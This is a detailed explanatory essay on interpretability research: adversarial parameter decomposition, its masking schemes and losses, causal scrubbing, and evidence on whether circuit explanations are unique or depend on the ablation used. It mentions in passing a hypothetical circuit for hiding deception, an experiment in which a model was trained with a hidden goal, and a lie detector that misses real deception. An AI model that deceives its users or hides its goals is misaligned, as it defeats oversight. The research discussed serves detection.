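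Rounding with a threshold above 0 can set masks lower than the method permits. A subcomponent with g = 0.3 should never have a mask below 0.3, but a threshold of 0.5 removes it completely. A bad reconstruction score under this rounding therefore doesn't violate the requirement, although it does suggest that subcomponents with intermediate values of g matter.

In the first three modes, the causal importances fix the masks completely, so each mode tests a single combination per input. Bushnaq and colleagues use these modes for evaluation but deliberately keep them out of training. They report that a decomposition trained on the second or third mode can easily reach almost perfect reconstruction in that mode without capturing any more of the target model's computation. They don't explain how, but one likely explanation is that the network that predicts the importances would then control the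 exact weights at every position. With tens of thousands of masks to set, a network of that size could steer the output itself. Varying the masks randomly or adversarially removes that precise control.

Bushnaq and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier research that learned masks over a network's weights and then used those masks directly as the ablation. Such a mask has been shown to work at only one setting. If the parts it removes were unnecessary, restoring half of each should do no harm, but they think the earlier masks are very unlikely to pass that test.

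Stochastic masks take little compute to produce, and one random draw per training step works about as well as several. At each step, the method masks a random number of the 24 matrices and leaves the rest unchanged, which covers a wider variety of ablations with no extra compute.

To find adversarial masks, an optimiser repeatedly calculates how the KL divergence from the target model's output would change with each r, moves every r slightly in the direction that increases the divergence, and resets any value that has left the range from 0 to 1. During training, the optimiser keeps its r values from one batch of text to the next and updates them three times per batch. This saves computation, but the decomposition might learn to keep the optimiser stuck at r values that do little damage. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore restart the optimiser on every batch, run it for more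 steps, and make it use the same r for each subcomponent on all the texts in the batch.

### What the training rewards

The full training objective is a weighted sum of five losses:

L = 0.5 × adversarial reconstruction + 0.5 × stochastic reconstruction + 0.0002 × importance minimality + 0.0001 × frequency minimality + 10⁷ × Delta penalty

The two reconstruction losses are KL divergences. On their own they would have a useless solution, in which every causal importance is 1. Every subcomponent's mask would then be 1 as well, and none of them would ever face an ablation. The importance minimality loss rules this out by charging for each causal importance:

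importance minimality = (1/T) × Σ gᵖ

where the sum runs over all subcomponents and all T token positions. The exponent p starts at 2 and falls steadily to 0.4 during training. A causal importance of 1 always costs 1, but one of 0.01 costs 0.0001 at the start and about 0.16 at the end. The loss therefore begins as a smooth penalty that is easy to optimise and ends as something closer to a count of active subcomponents.

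An SAE could not use an exponent of 2 in the same way, because it could reduce the penalty from 1 to ½² + ½² = ½ by replacing one latent of strength 1 with two identical latents of strength ½. Bushnaq and colleagues explain in the SPD paper that splitting a needed subcomponent in half instead doubles the penalty, because the model still needs both halves and each keeps a causal importance of about 1.

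The frequency minimality loss addresses the problem that a rank-one matrix can contain two unrelated mechanisms. If both respond to the same direction V and write along U_A and U_B, their sum is (U_A + U_B)Vᵀ, which still has rank one. Separating them can't lower the importance minimality loss, because at least one of the two will be active whenever the combined subcomponent was. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such mergers, mostly in subcomponents that took part in one computation when their response was strongly positive and in an unrelated one when it was strongly negative.

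They therefore added a charge that grows faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is needed. If its causal importance is 1 on *n* tokens of a batch and 0 elsewhere, the charge is proportional to

n × log₂(1 + n)

For a subcomponent needed on 1,000 tokens, this comes to about 9,970. For two subcomponents needed on 500 tokens each, the total is about 8,970, so separating the mechanisms lowers it by a tenth. Bushnaq and colleagues offer a justification based on description length, arguing that an error in a frequently used subcomponent affects more tokens, so the subcomponent must be specified more precisely, which takes more bits. They also say they found the formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best choice.

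This loss also rewards breaking up a general mechanism. If one piece of the weights handles every plural noun, replacing it with a separate piece for each noun would lower the loss. Only the reconstruction losses prevent this, so the method depends on those losses being strict.

### The lookup table

Bushnaq and colleagues make the point with a decomposition that is useless by design. For every input x in the training data, they invent a low-rank set of weights θₓ that, used alone, gives the target model's output on x. Each θₓ has a causal importance of 1 on x and 0 on all other inputs. One last part contains the difference between the target model's weights and the sum of all the θₓ, and its causal importance is 0 on every input.

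This decomposition is only a table of inputs and outputs, but it is ideal by the usual standards. The parts sum to the model's weights, only one is active on each input, and that one reproduces the output perfectly. One could invent the θₓ without looking inside the target model, and they would not help predict what the model does with a new text.

A model with a single weight shows why the stricter test rejects the lookup table. Suppose the model multiplies its input by 3, and the training data consist of the inputs 1 and 2. The lookup table has one part for each input, both equal to 3, and a last part equal to −3, which brings the total back to 3. On the input 1, the first part alone gives the right answer, 3. The second part is supposedly unneeded there, but switching it on as well changes the answer to 6. If exactly one part is needed for each input, the only decomposition that passes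 is a single part equal to 3, which is the correct account of this model.

In a larger network, an entry in the table could pass if it affected no input but its own. A network that had actually memorised a few sentences might contain something like this. But a language model processes far more distinct inputs than it has dimensions, so entries for all of them would almost certainly interfere with one another.

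### Combining explanations of single inputs

The same property allows researchers to combine explanations. Suppose that a set of parts S₁ explains the model's output on input x₁, and another set S₂ explains its output on x₂. If the decomposition passes the stricter test, a model that contains both sets should work on both inputs:

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ and S₂)

f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ and S₂)

On x₁, the parts that belong only to S₂ are unneeded, and switching them fully on is one of the permitted ablations, so reconstruction must still hold with them on. The usual test does not guarantee this. In the lookup table, for example, the parts for inputs 1 and 2 each give the right output alone but the wrong output when both are on.

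Bushnaq and colleagues hope to use this to work upwards from single texts to narrow behaviours, such as closing brackets or choosing pronouns, and then to larger parts of the model. Combining the explanations of every input would include every subcomponent in use, so the result would be very nearly the target model. They say it is still unclear whether their published decomposition is robust enough for this.

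The requirement also matters for editing. Suppose someone tries to make a model forget biology by removing the subcomponents it needs only for texts about biology. Those subcomponents are unneeded on a text about cooking, so the edit is a permitted ablation there and the model should behave as before. The usual test would show only that the model behaves as before when *all* the subcomponents unneeded for cooking are removed at once, which nobody would do in practice.

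A decomposition can pass the stricter test and still leave out parts that the model relies on. The masks vary only the parts marked as unneeded, whereas Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion removes parts of the proposed circuit. They imagine a model with two identical circuits. A decomposition can mark the first as needed and the second as unneeded. It passes because the output is right whatever happens to the second circuit, as long as the first stays on. It also has a lower minimality loss than a decomposition that marks both as needed.

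In that example, the first circuit has a causal importance of 1 even though the model would give the same answer without it. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues accept this consequence. They note that networks can sometimes repair themselves after an ablation, so a subcomponent may be causally important for an output that doesn't depend on it in the ordinary sense. The causal importances therefore identify a set of parts sufficient to produce the output, but they don't show that the model has no other way of producing it.

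### From attributions to adversarial masks

The stricter test developed over three methods. *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, by Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, introduced the first, APD, in January 2025. APD splits the network into components that each have as many weights as the network itself. For every input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then adds up the k components with the highest estimates, runs the network with only their sum, and trains them to match the original output. Other losses make the components sum to the original network's weights and penalise components that span more ranks or layers than necessary. APD therefore trains on only one combination of components per input, just as the usual test checks only one.

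Half a year later, in the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues gave three reasons to replace APD. The first was its memory use. The 24 matrices of the 67-million-parameter model contain about 28 million weights, so 10,000 APD components would require storing about 280 billion numbers. The 38,912 rank-one subcomponents require about 121 million.

The second reason was that APD requires a researcher to choose k, the number of components the network uses, in advance. Nobody knows this number for a real model, and APD found the right parts of toy networks only within a narrow range of settings.

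The third was that gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component, because they measure the effect of a very small change. For example, if an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a slight change to its input barely alters its behaviour, so the gradient is close to zero. Removing the input altogether, however, could redirect the head to another token. If such estimates are wrong, APD trains the wrong components to reproduce the model's output.

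SPD replaced APD's gradients and choice of k with predicted causal importances and random masks. It ablates parts and measures the result, so it doesn't have to estimate the effect of removing them. The random-mask loss began as a way to check decompositions, and then Stefan Heimersheim, one of APD's developers, suggested training on an early version of it. APD's complexity penalty also made its components too small, with lengths about 0.9 times the true ones in the networks that compress features into fewer dimensions. SPD avoids this by penalising the causal importances rather than the size of the weights.

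Random masks worked in many toy networks, but several problems appeared in language models. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say that they had underestimated the importance of the worst case. If reconstruction were perfect, random sampling would eventually be enough, since every combination of masks would have to give an error of zero. With an imperfect decomposition, a low average can hide large errors. Suppose that the output breaks down only when one particular mask is above 0.9 and three others are below 0.1. Random sampling produces this combination about once in 10,000 draws on average, so an error of 10 nats there adds only 0.001 nats to the average. An optimiser that follows the gradient has a much better chance of finding it.

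Random masks also almost never remove nearly all the unneeded subcomponents together, which is the one case that the usual test covers. With more than 9,700 independent draws between 0 and 1 at each position, the average of r is almost always between 0.49 and 0.51. Bushnaq and colleagues did a control run without the adversarial loss, keeping everything else the same. The run with the adversarial loss did better, especially at small values of r, where little remains of the unneeded subcomponents. This may be because random sampling so rarely covers that case.

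The new method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), keeps the stochastic loss alongside the adversarial one, mainly to stop training from stalling early on. It adds the frequency minimality loss and the Delta-components. It also predicts causal importance in a much more elaborate way. SPD used a tiny network to predict each subcomponent's importance, using only how strongly that subcomponent responded to the current input. VPD's predictor can also account for what happens elsewhere in the model, which can matter because a later layer may suppress a subcomponent's effect.

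One of the smaller changes concerns SPD's masks, which could fall slightly below zero and so reverse a subcomponent's effect instead of removing it. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this made training unstable. It was also largely why SPD split a mechanism into too many pieces in one toy network when the minimality loss was too strong. They had originally attributed the splitting to the strength of that loss.

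### Causal scrubbing

The idea that an explanation commits its author to claiming that certain changes to the model are harmless is older than parameter decomposition. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in December 2022 by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, turned this idea into a general test for explanations written by people. Its starting point was that researchers had mostly judged such explanations by improvised methods that relied on their own understanding of each case.

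The researcher states a hypothesis as two diagrams. One shows how the model's activations depend on each other, and the other shows a simpler computation that supposedly explains them. A mapping matches activations to steps in that computation. In Redwood Research's example, the model receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that activation A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of them is, while the third number and activation C are irrelevant.

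This hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement. Activations that represent the same thing are interchangeable. For example, the first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's value on the second input should work equally well when the model runs on the first. Anything irrelevant can come from a random input. This includes C and the effect of the second and third numbers on A. The algorithm works backwards from the output, making as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows in a single run. It repeats this for many inputs and compares the average loss with the original model's. If the hypothesis is right, the two losses should be about the same.

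The test checks only which inputs a part treats alike. A hypothesis that A represents whether the first number is 3 or *less* would therefore permit the same replacements and get the same score. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test is "not strong enough to eliminate all incorrect hypotheses".

Causal scrubbing and VPD share the principle that a good explanation should survive every change it implies is harmless. In causal scrubbing, a person must supply the parts and say what each one represents, whereas VPD learns the parts and doesn't require an interpretation of them. VPD can therefore test a decomposition before anyone understands it, but passing the test doesn't show that anyone's interpretation of a subcomponent is correct. Causal scrubbing also chooses its replacements at random and averages the results, so it is more like the stochastic mode than the adversarial one and could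 likewise miss a rare but disastrous combination.

The two methods also ablate differently. Redwood Research objects to both zero and mean ablation because either can put the model in an unnatural state. It prefers inserting activations from another input, which keeps the values in their usual range and removes only their connection to the current text. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that they don't have to choose a replacement value for activations because they scale the weights instead. But a mask of 0 still deletes a subcomponent's contribution, so a version of the objection applies to their method too.

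Causal scrubbing tests whether the model uses the information a part carries about the current text, while VPD tests whether the model needs the part at all. The two methods would give different results for a subcomponent that contributes the same vector on every input, if later layers rely on that vector. Inserting the subcomponent's value from another text changes nothing, so causal scrubbing would treat it as irrelevant to any particular prediction. Removing it damages the output, so VPD would give it a high causal importance on every token.

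## The case that reconstruction cannot identify mechanisms

The two previous arguments assume that few accounts of a model can pass a demanding test, and that the accounts that pass resemble what the model does. Sceptics doubt both assumptions. Researchers who have listed every possible account of a very small network have found that a great many pass, including some that contradict each other.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

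Statisticians call a model identifiable if data could, in principle, determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the same sense. One of their networks computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

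An exhaustive search of this network's circuits found 85 that still gave the right answer on all the test data when everything else was deleted. The next step was to look for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. A reading gives every neuron a gate, such as AND or OR, and a threshold above which its activation counts as 1, and it is valid if the gates always agree with the activations. The 85 circuits had about 536 valid readings each on average, or roughly 45,500 in total.

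Another XOR network of the same size shows where these readings come from. One of its sparsest circuits has 24 readings. A neuron in its first layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. This neuron computes "not both" with a threshold of −0.003 and "neither" with a threshold of 0.321. A neuron in the next layer receives a "not both" signal and a "neither" signal, and we can read it either as the OR of the two or as a copy of the first. These two readings differ only when "neither" is true and "not both" is false, which never happens.

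Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that implement it. To test a match, they copied some neurons' activations from a run on a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried two algorithms for XOR on the first network. Both matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways of placing them among the neurons. Intervening on a network's internal values therefore does not guarantee a unique explanation.

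The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one reading.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, and a circuit passes if it gets the right answer on all of them, whereas a decomposition of a language model has to match whole probability distributions on a vast range of texts. Some of the ambiguity comes from treating a neuron with three levels of activity as a two-valued gate. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but it did not fall significantly further beyond four gates.

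But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why. They also doubt that sparsity can be used to choose between explanations, since it seems odd to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node.

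### Alternatives inside language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of its parts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this for groups of 12 neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' activations from a run on the first step alone, which usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then repeated this with all 4,096 subsets of the group.

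A few neurons were often enough to change a model's answer. For some of the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it alone. This happened for 3 of 10 such questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. Showing that a group of neurons can change an answer therefore doesn't show that those neurons, rather than others, are responsible for it. However, this is only indirect evidence about reconstruction, because changing one answer is much easier than reproducing a model's output.

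Networks that behave identically can also differ inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks that read a sequence one item at a time and were trained to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All were 100% accurate. The smallest set of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Even a complete record of a network's outputs would not show how many units carried the answer.

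Circuits that pass can differ without being rival mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models, all for copying a token that appeared earlier in the text. They used common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. The circuits had noticeably different connections, but those found on common tokens also worked on rare ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance.

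Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search algorithm was picking from many interchangeable versions of the same mechanism, which makes the large counts less alarming. But someone with only one of these circuits could not tell which of its connections belonged to the core.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

A reconstruction score also depends on how researchers remove the parts outside the explanation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two used the same procedure. For example, the studies differed in whether they removed whole components or single connections, and in what they replaced the removed parts with.

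Miller and colleagues then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing between two names, which had recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Removing single connections instead of whole attention heads raised the score, and the median went well above 100% in the version closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit. Replacing activations with values from another sentence instead of an average lowered the score. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name the higher logit. Miller and colleagues point out that such scores would have made the original researchers much less confident and might have led them to a different circuit.

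The problem remains even when the correct program is known. Miller and colleagues studied a compiled transformer that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far were "x". One of its connections carries the position of each token to an attention layer. Positions are the same in every text, so replacing this signal with its value from another text changes nothing, and by that test the connection doesn't belong in the circuit. It does belong if the test is to set the signal to zero, because that removes the position information.

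Earlier researchers had graded three circuit-finding algorithms against a reference circuit defined by zero ablation, although the algorithms themselves replaced activations with values from other texts. None recovered that circuit fully, but all three perfectly recovered the reference circuit defined by their own ablation method.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. In the example with two names, zero ablation tests both the mechanism that makes the model produce a name at all and the mechanism that selects which name. Mean ablation holds the first fixed and tests only the second. On this view, each score can be correct for the task its ablation defines, but it is a mistake to treat any one score as the circuit's faithfulness in general.

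Yavuz found a similar disagreement in a trained model answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect either, because these activations barely change from one question to the next. The model depends on these neurons, but there is no sign that they carry information about any particular city, so the 27% drop is weaker evidence than it seems that they help the model recall capitals.

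Some results are more stable across ablation methods. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a method for finding the backup heads in GPT-2 small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under four kinds of ablation, while ablating heads one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) checked for this kind of stability by repeating its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. A result that holds under several ablations is more credible, but many other results may hold under them too.

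### Whether the computation is sparse

It may also be wrong to assume that a model uses only a few of its parts at a time. If it uses most of them, a sparse account must leave something out, however well researchers test it.

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, tried to measure this in 13 language models with between 0.5 and 13 billion parameters. They treated each model as a network of connections between token positions and layers, kept the connections that carried the largest vectors, and set the rest to zero. They then compared the remaining model's distribution Q with the full model's distribution P, using the total variation distance:

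distance = ½ × Σ |P − Q|

This ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It is 0.3 in the earlier example, where (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) became (0.5, 0.1, 0.4).

In all 13 models, the average distance fell roughly in a straight line as connections were added, with no bend to suggest that a few connections accounted for most of the drop. In one seven-billion-parameter model, keeping about 30% of the connections was enough to recover the most likely next token but not the rest of the distribution. Some inputs needed far fewer connections than others, and rarer words generally needed more.

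This is a serious problem for explanations that consist of a handful of attention heads, but it is weaker evidence against sparsity in general. The connections with the largest vectors may not be the most useful, so a different selection of the same size might have done better. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge this and the drawbacks of zero ablation. They also used large units, counting an entire MLP layer as a single connection at each position. A model could use most of its heads and layers on every token while using only a few rank-one pieces of each.

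The 2026 decomposition suggests that the 67-million-parameter model does something like this, but substituting the decomposition also raises the loss. The rise could be due to imperfect training or to computation that isn't sparse, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

An early objection to the 2026 paper was that the most important circuits may be useful on many tokens. A circuit for hiding deception, for example, might rarely be active on ordinary text but active much of the time in a model trying to deceive its users. VPD can find mechanisms that are used almost everywhere. Bushnaq and colleagues report that two subcomponents, one in a query matrix and one in a key matrix, capture an attention layer's general tendency to look at the previous token.

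The method has difficulty when several mechanisms in the same layer are needed on every token. If every part has a causal importance of 1 everywhere, no mask can vary, and any split of the weights passes. The method can in principle separate mechanisms that are idle at different times, but it is unclear how well it would do so if each were idle on only one token in a hundred.

### Judging a method by its use

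Some sceptics would accept evidence from a test in which someone other than the researcher knows the answer, and others would accept success at a practical task.

The best-known case for practical tasks comes from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that recovered more of the loss at a given sparsity. In hindsight, they didn't know how to interpret this improvement. Perfect reconstruction would have been extremely valuable but seemed unrealistic, and they could not say how small the error had to be or what a smaller one would allow them to do. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda argued for work that researchers can check on today's models.

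The team recommends "proxy tasks", which are measurable tasks chosen because success would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal. They say they learned far more from these than from reconstruction. For example, they predicted that classifiers built on SAE latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

A proxy task can also test understanding directly. In one experiment the team describes, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to discover it. This is close to a test against ground truth, because the researchers who trained the model know the right answer. But that answer is the model's goal, and finding it doesn't require a correct list of the model's parts.

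Results also depend on the intended use, which a single ranking of methods by usefulness would miss. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than those that used the model's original activations. Peng and colleagues are not surprised by this result, because a reconstruction contains less information than the original. They think SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, as when searching for what makes people click on a headline.

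Practical success has the same weakness as reconstruction, since a method can succeed for the wrong reason. The DeepMind team describes a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which could score perfectly on a benchmark and fail on real deception. Usefulness also doesn't identify a mechanism. That may not matter to someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, but using usefulness to judge whether a decomposition is correct only replaces one indirect test with another.

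### How far stricter ablations help

Supporters of stricter tests can reply that much of the evidence for scepticism comes from weak tests. For instance, Méloux and colleagues' circuit search deleted everything outside a circuit at once. Some of the 85 circuits might fail if the deleted parts were partly restored in different combinations, as VPD requires.

There is good evidence that stricter tests reject more accounts. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, including connections outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, in early results, a single condition from causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation,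 even in models trained to have simple circuits.

But a test that rejects more accounts can still leave more than one. The 75 copying circuits remained interchangeable under the stricter version of Bayat Makou and colleagues' test, and that version revealed the overlap between them.

VPD's test also can't choose between a set of parts that passes on some input and any larger set that contains it. The larger set must pass too, because it leaves fewer parts free to vary. The choice therefore depends on the preference for fewer parts. Even that preference may not give a unique answer, since a model with two identical circuits has two smallest sets that pass. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable in general.

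Finally, stricter masks test which parts a model needs but provide little evidence about what those parts do. In the small XOR network, a researcher could test whether the next neuron computes an OR or copies its first input by forcing the "not both" and "neither" signals into the combination that never occurs naturally. This would test the interpretation, which VPD's masks are not designed to do.

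## Which masking scheme counts, and how much robustness to ask for

The 2026 decomposition matches its target model closely under some masks and fails completely under others. How well these results support the decomposition therefore depends on which masks should count.

### About 205 active parts per token

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the target model on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, for 100,000 steps, or about 52 billion tokens. Each of its four layers has six attention heads and 3,072 neurons. They decomposed the six weight matrices in each layer but not the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and back, which holds more than half of the model's weights. The decomposition therefore covers about 28 million of the model's 67 million weights.

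Every layer had room for 9,728 subcomponents, and most went unused. In the table below, a subcomponent is alive if its average causal importance was above one millionth at the end of training, and active on a token if its causal importance on that token was above zero.

| Layer | Alive | Active per token | Active share of those alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
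| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

The last column is easy to misread, because a decomposition could lower it by keeping thousands of subcomponents that it almost never uses. Bushnaq and colleagues advise comparing L0 with the rank of the original matrices instead. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. Here it is at most 768, so anyone could write each matrix as a sum of 768 rank-one pieces that are all active on every token, which would explain nothing. The published decomposition is very sparse by this standard. It uses about 8.5 subcomponents per matrix (205/24) on a typical token, and the average is about 15 even in layer 3.

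Some subcomponents are active on nearly every token. For example, the query and key subcomponents behind layer 1's attention to the previous token are needed on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues also trust layer 1's decomposition the least of any layer's. They suspect that it is somewhat pathological, partly because the layer's MLP subcomponents seem to interact with each other unusually often.

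### The loss under each mask

All the losses below leave out the Delta-components. The fourth column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gives to the right token.

| Masks | CE loss | CE degradation | Right token | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | – | 1 in 15.0 | 100% |
| Unmasked | 2.72 | 0.01 | 1 in 15.2 | 82.4% |
| Stochastic | 2.84 | 0.13 | 1 in 17.1 | 26.9% |
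| Rounded, threshold 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 1 in 18.9 | 11.8% |
| Rounded, threshold 0.1 | 2.95 | 0.24 | 1 in 19.1 | 11.3% |
| Causal importance as mask | 2.99 | 0.28 | 1 in 19.9 | 9.4% |
| Rounded, threshold 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 1 in 20.5 | 8.0% |

Stochastic masks do better than rounded ones, even though rounded masks keep every needed subcomponent at full strength. This is probably because a rounded mask removes the other subcomponents completely, while a stochastic mask leaves each of them about half on.

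Three of the rows correspond to different values of r in the mask formula, m = g + (1 − g) × r. Unmasked runs have r = 1 everywhere, stochastic runs have an average r of one half, and using the causal importance as the mask means r = 0. The losses are 2.72, 2.84 and 2.99, so the middle value of r gives a loss nearly halfway between the other two. If the subcomponents marked as unneeded made no difference, all three losses would be the same. Instead, the loss seems to rise roughly in proportion to how much of them is removed. Each one may contribute very little, but together they lower the loss by about a quarter of a nat.

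Another likely reason is that the decomposition was trained for 400,000 steps on stochastic masks, which are almost never close to rounded ones. The table doesn't let us tell the two explanations apart.

In the rounded rows, removing the subcomponents with causal importances between 0 and 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.01, so a count that ignored them would be lower than 205 and almost as accurate. Also removing those between 0.1 and 0.5 raises the loss by another 0.07.

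The count of 205 active subcomponents applies to the first rounded row, the only test in the table that keeps every subcomponent with a causal importance above zero at full strength and removes the rest. The scores for the claim that about 205 subcomponents reproduce the model's output are therefore a loss of 2.94 and 11.8% of the compute. The better stochastic score doesn't apply to that claim, because thousands of other subcomponents are partly on in that test.

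Cross-entropy (CE) loss also understates how much the output changes. In a separate evaluation with stochastic masks, the KL divergence from the target model was 0.24 nats, compared with a CE degradation of 0.13, even though that evaluation masked only a random selection of the matrices at a time. Some of the changes in the predicted probabilities evidently had little effect on CE loss on real text.

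### Why 0.3 nats costs 92% of the compute

Compute recovered falls steeply because the target model improved so slowly late in training. Its loss reached 3.02 after about 8,000 steps, and the remaining 92,000 steps lowered it by only 0.31. Lowering the loss by 0.01 nats took roughly 500 steps around step 10,000 and about 17,600 steps at the end of training.

The true figure is probably even lower than 8%. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, fell gradually over all 100,000 steps, and lowering it usually reduces the loss. In a run planned to end after 8,000 steps, the learning rate would have fallen further by then, and the final loss would probably have been below 3.02. Such a run could therefore have reached 3.02 in fewer than 8,000 steps.

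Bushnaq and colleagues compare their results with the only other published figure they know of, the 10% recovered by Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 SAE. That SAE replaced a single layer, while the parameter decomposition covers every layer and recovers between 8% and 27%, depending on the mask. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this result favorable but warn that the comparison assumes both target models used their training compute about equally efficiently, which may not be true.

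The lower end of their range is the fairer comparison with the SAE. An SAE's reconstruction contains nothing from its inactive latents, so its closest equivalents here are the rounded masks and the causal importances used as masks. These recover 8% to 12%, about the same as the SAE, though for a whole model instead of one layer.

The caveat about efficiency may favor the decomposition. The small model was trained on nearly 800 tokens per weight, while a common rule of thumb puts the most efficient amount at about 20. Its loss was therefore improving very slowly by the end, so even a small error corresponds to a large reduction in training compute. But GPT-4's training details are not public, and the two models also differ in size and in how hard their activations are to reconstruct. The comparison shows that the decomposition's score is respectable, but it isn't enough to rank the two methods.

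### Training on the test

The rounded scores and the score with causal importances as masks are informative only because training did not use those masks. If it had, Bushnaq and colleagues warn, almost perfect scores would be trivial.

A decomposition can get such a score by splitting a general mechanism into pieces for particular inputs. Suppose a matrix leaves every vector in a plane unchanged. Two rank-one pieces are enough to do this, and most inputs need both. A decomposition could instead use 18 pieces, each pointing ten degrees away from the next, and mark only the one closest to the current input as needed. L0 would fall from two to one, and the output would still be almost exactly right with the other 17 pieces removed, because the input is never more than five degrees from the nearest piece.

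Stochastic masks reveal the trick because they leave the other 17 pieces at half strength on average, which makes the output about five times too long without the Delta-component. Training only with the causal importances as masks would not penalize this.

Some rows of the loss table are therefore stronger evidence than others. Training directly optimised the loss under stochastic masks, so 2.84 partly measures how well that training worked. The loss under rounded masks is worse, at 2.94, but the decomposition wasn't optimised for it. If a later decomposition reached 2.75 with rounded masks, we would first have to check whether it had been trained on them.

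### What an optimiser can find

Bushnaq and colleagues consider reconstruction under adversarial masks their most important measure. They tested it on 128 texts of 512 tokens each. They started from fresh masks and gave the optimiser between 20 and 320 steps to find the worst ones. The last column of the table is e raised to the KL divergence, which is the typical factor by which a token the target model considers likely becomes less likely.

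| Optimiser steps | KL divergence (nats) | Likely tokens become less likely by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 1.35 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 3.84 | 46 |
| 160 | 25.3 | about 90 billion |
| 320 | 40.2 | about 3 × 10¹⁷ |

At 20 steps, the damage is noticeable but limited. Text generated under such masks is still not entirely nonsensical, which surprised Bushnaq and colleagues. They attribute this to the optimiser being able to change only subcomponents marked as unneeded.

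With the masks found in 160 steps, the model's predictions are useless. The KL divergence of a uniform guess over all tokens from the target model is 10.8 nats minus the average entropy of the target model's predictions. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and it should be close to the loss of 2.71 if the model's confidence is about right. A uniform guess would therefore score about 8 nats. The masked model's score is three times as high, so it must be confidently predicting the wrong tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition "clearly not at all robust" at this point.

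These figures conflict with the literal meaning of a causal importance of zero, because some combinations of supposedly harmless ablations destroy the output. The question is whether those combinations matter.

The number of attack steps is an awkward unit for setting a robustness requirement, because how far an optimiser gets in 20 steps also depends on how large each step is. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend using smaller steps when there are more of them, so that a longer search is also more precise, and they expect deeper models to need more steps. A KL divergence of 0.83 at 20 steps is therefore meaningful only for this model and this optimiser. It is hard to say whether 0.83 is good without running the same attack on some other way of splitting the weights, such as into random rank-one pieces.

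### Decompositions without adversarial training

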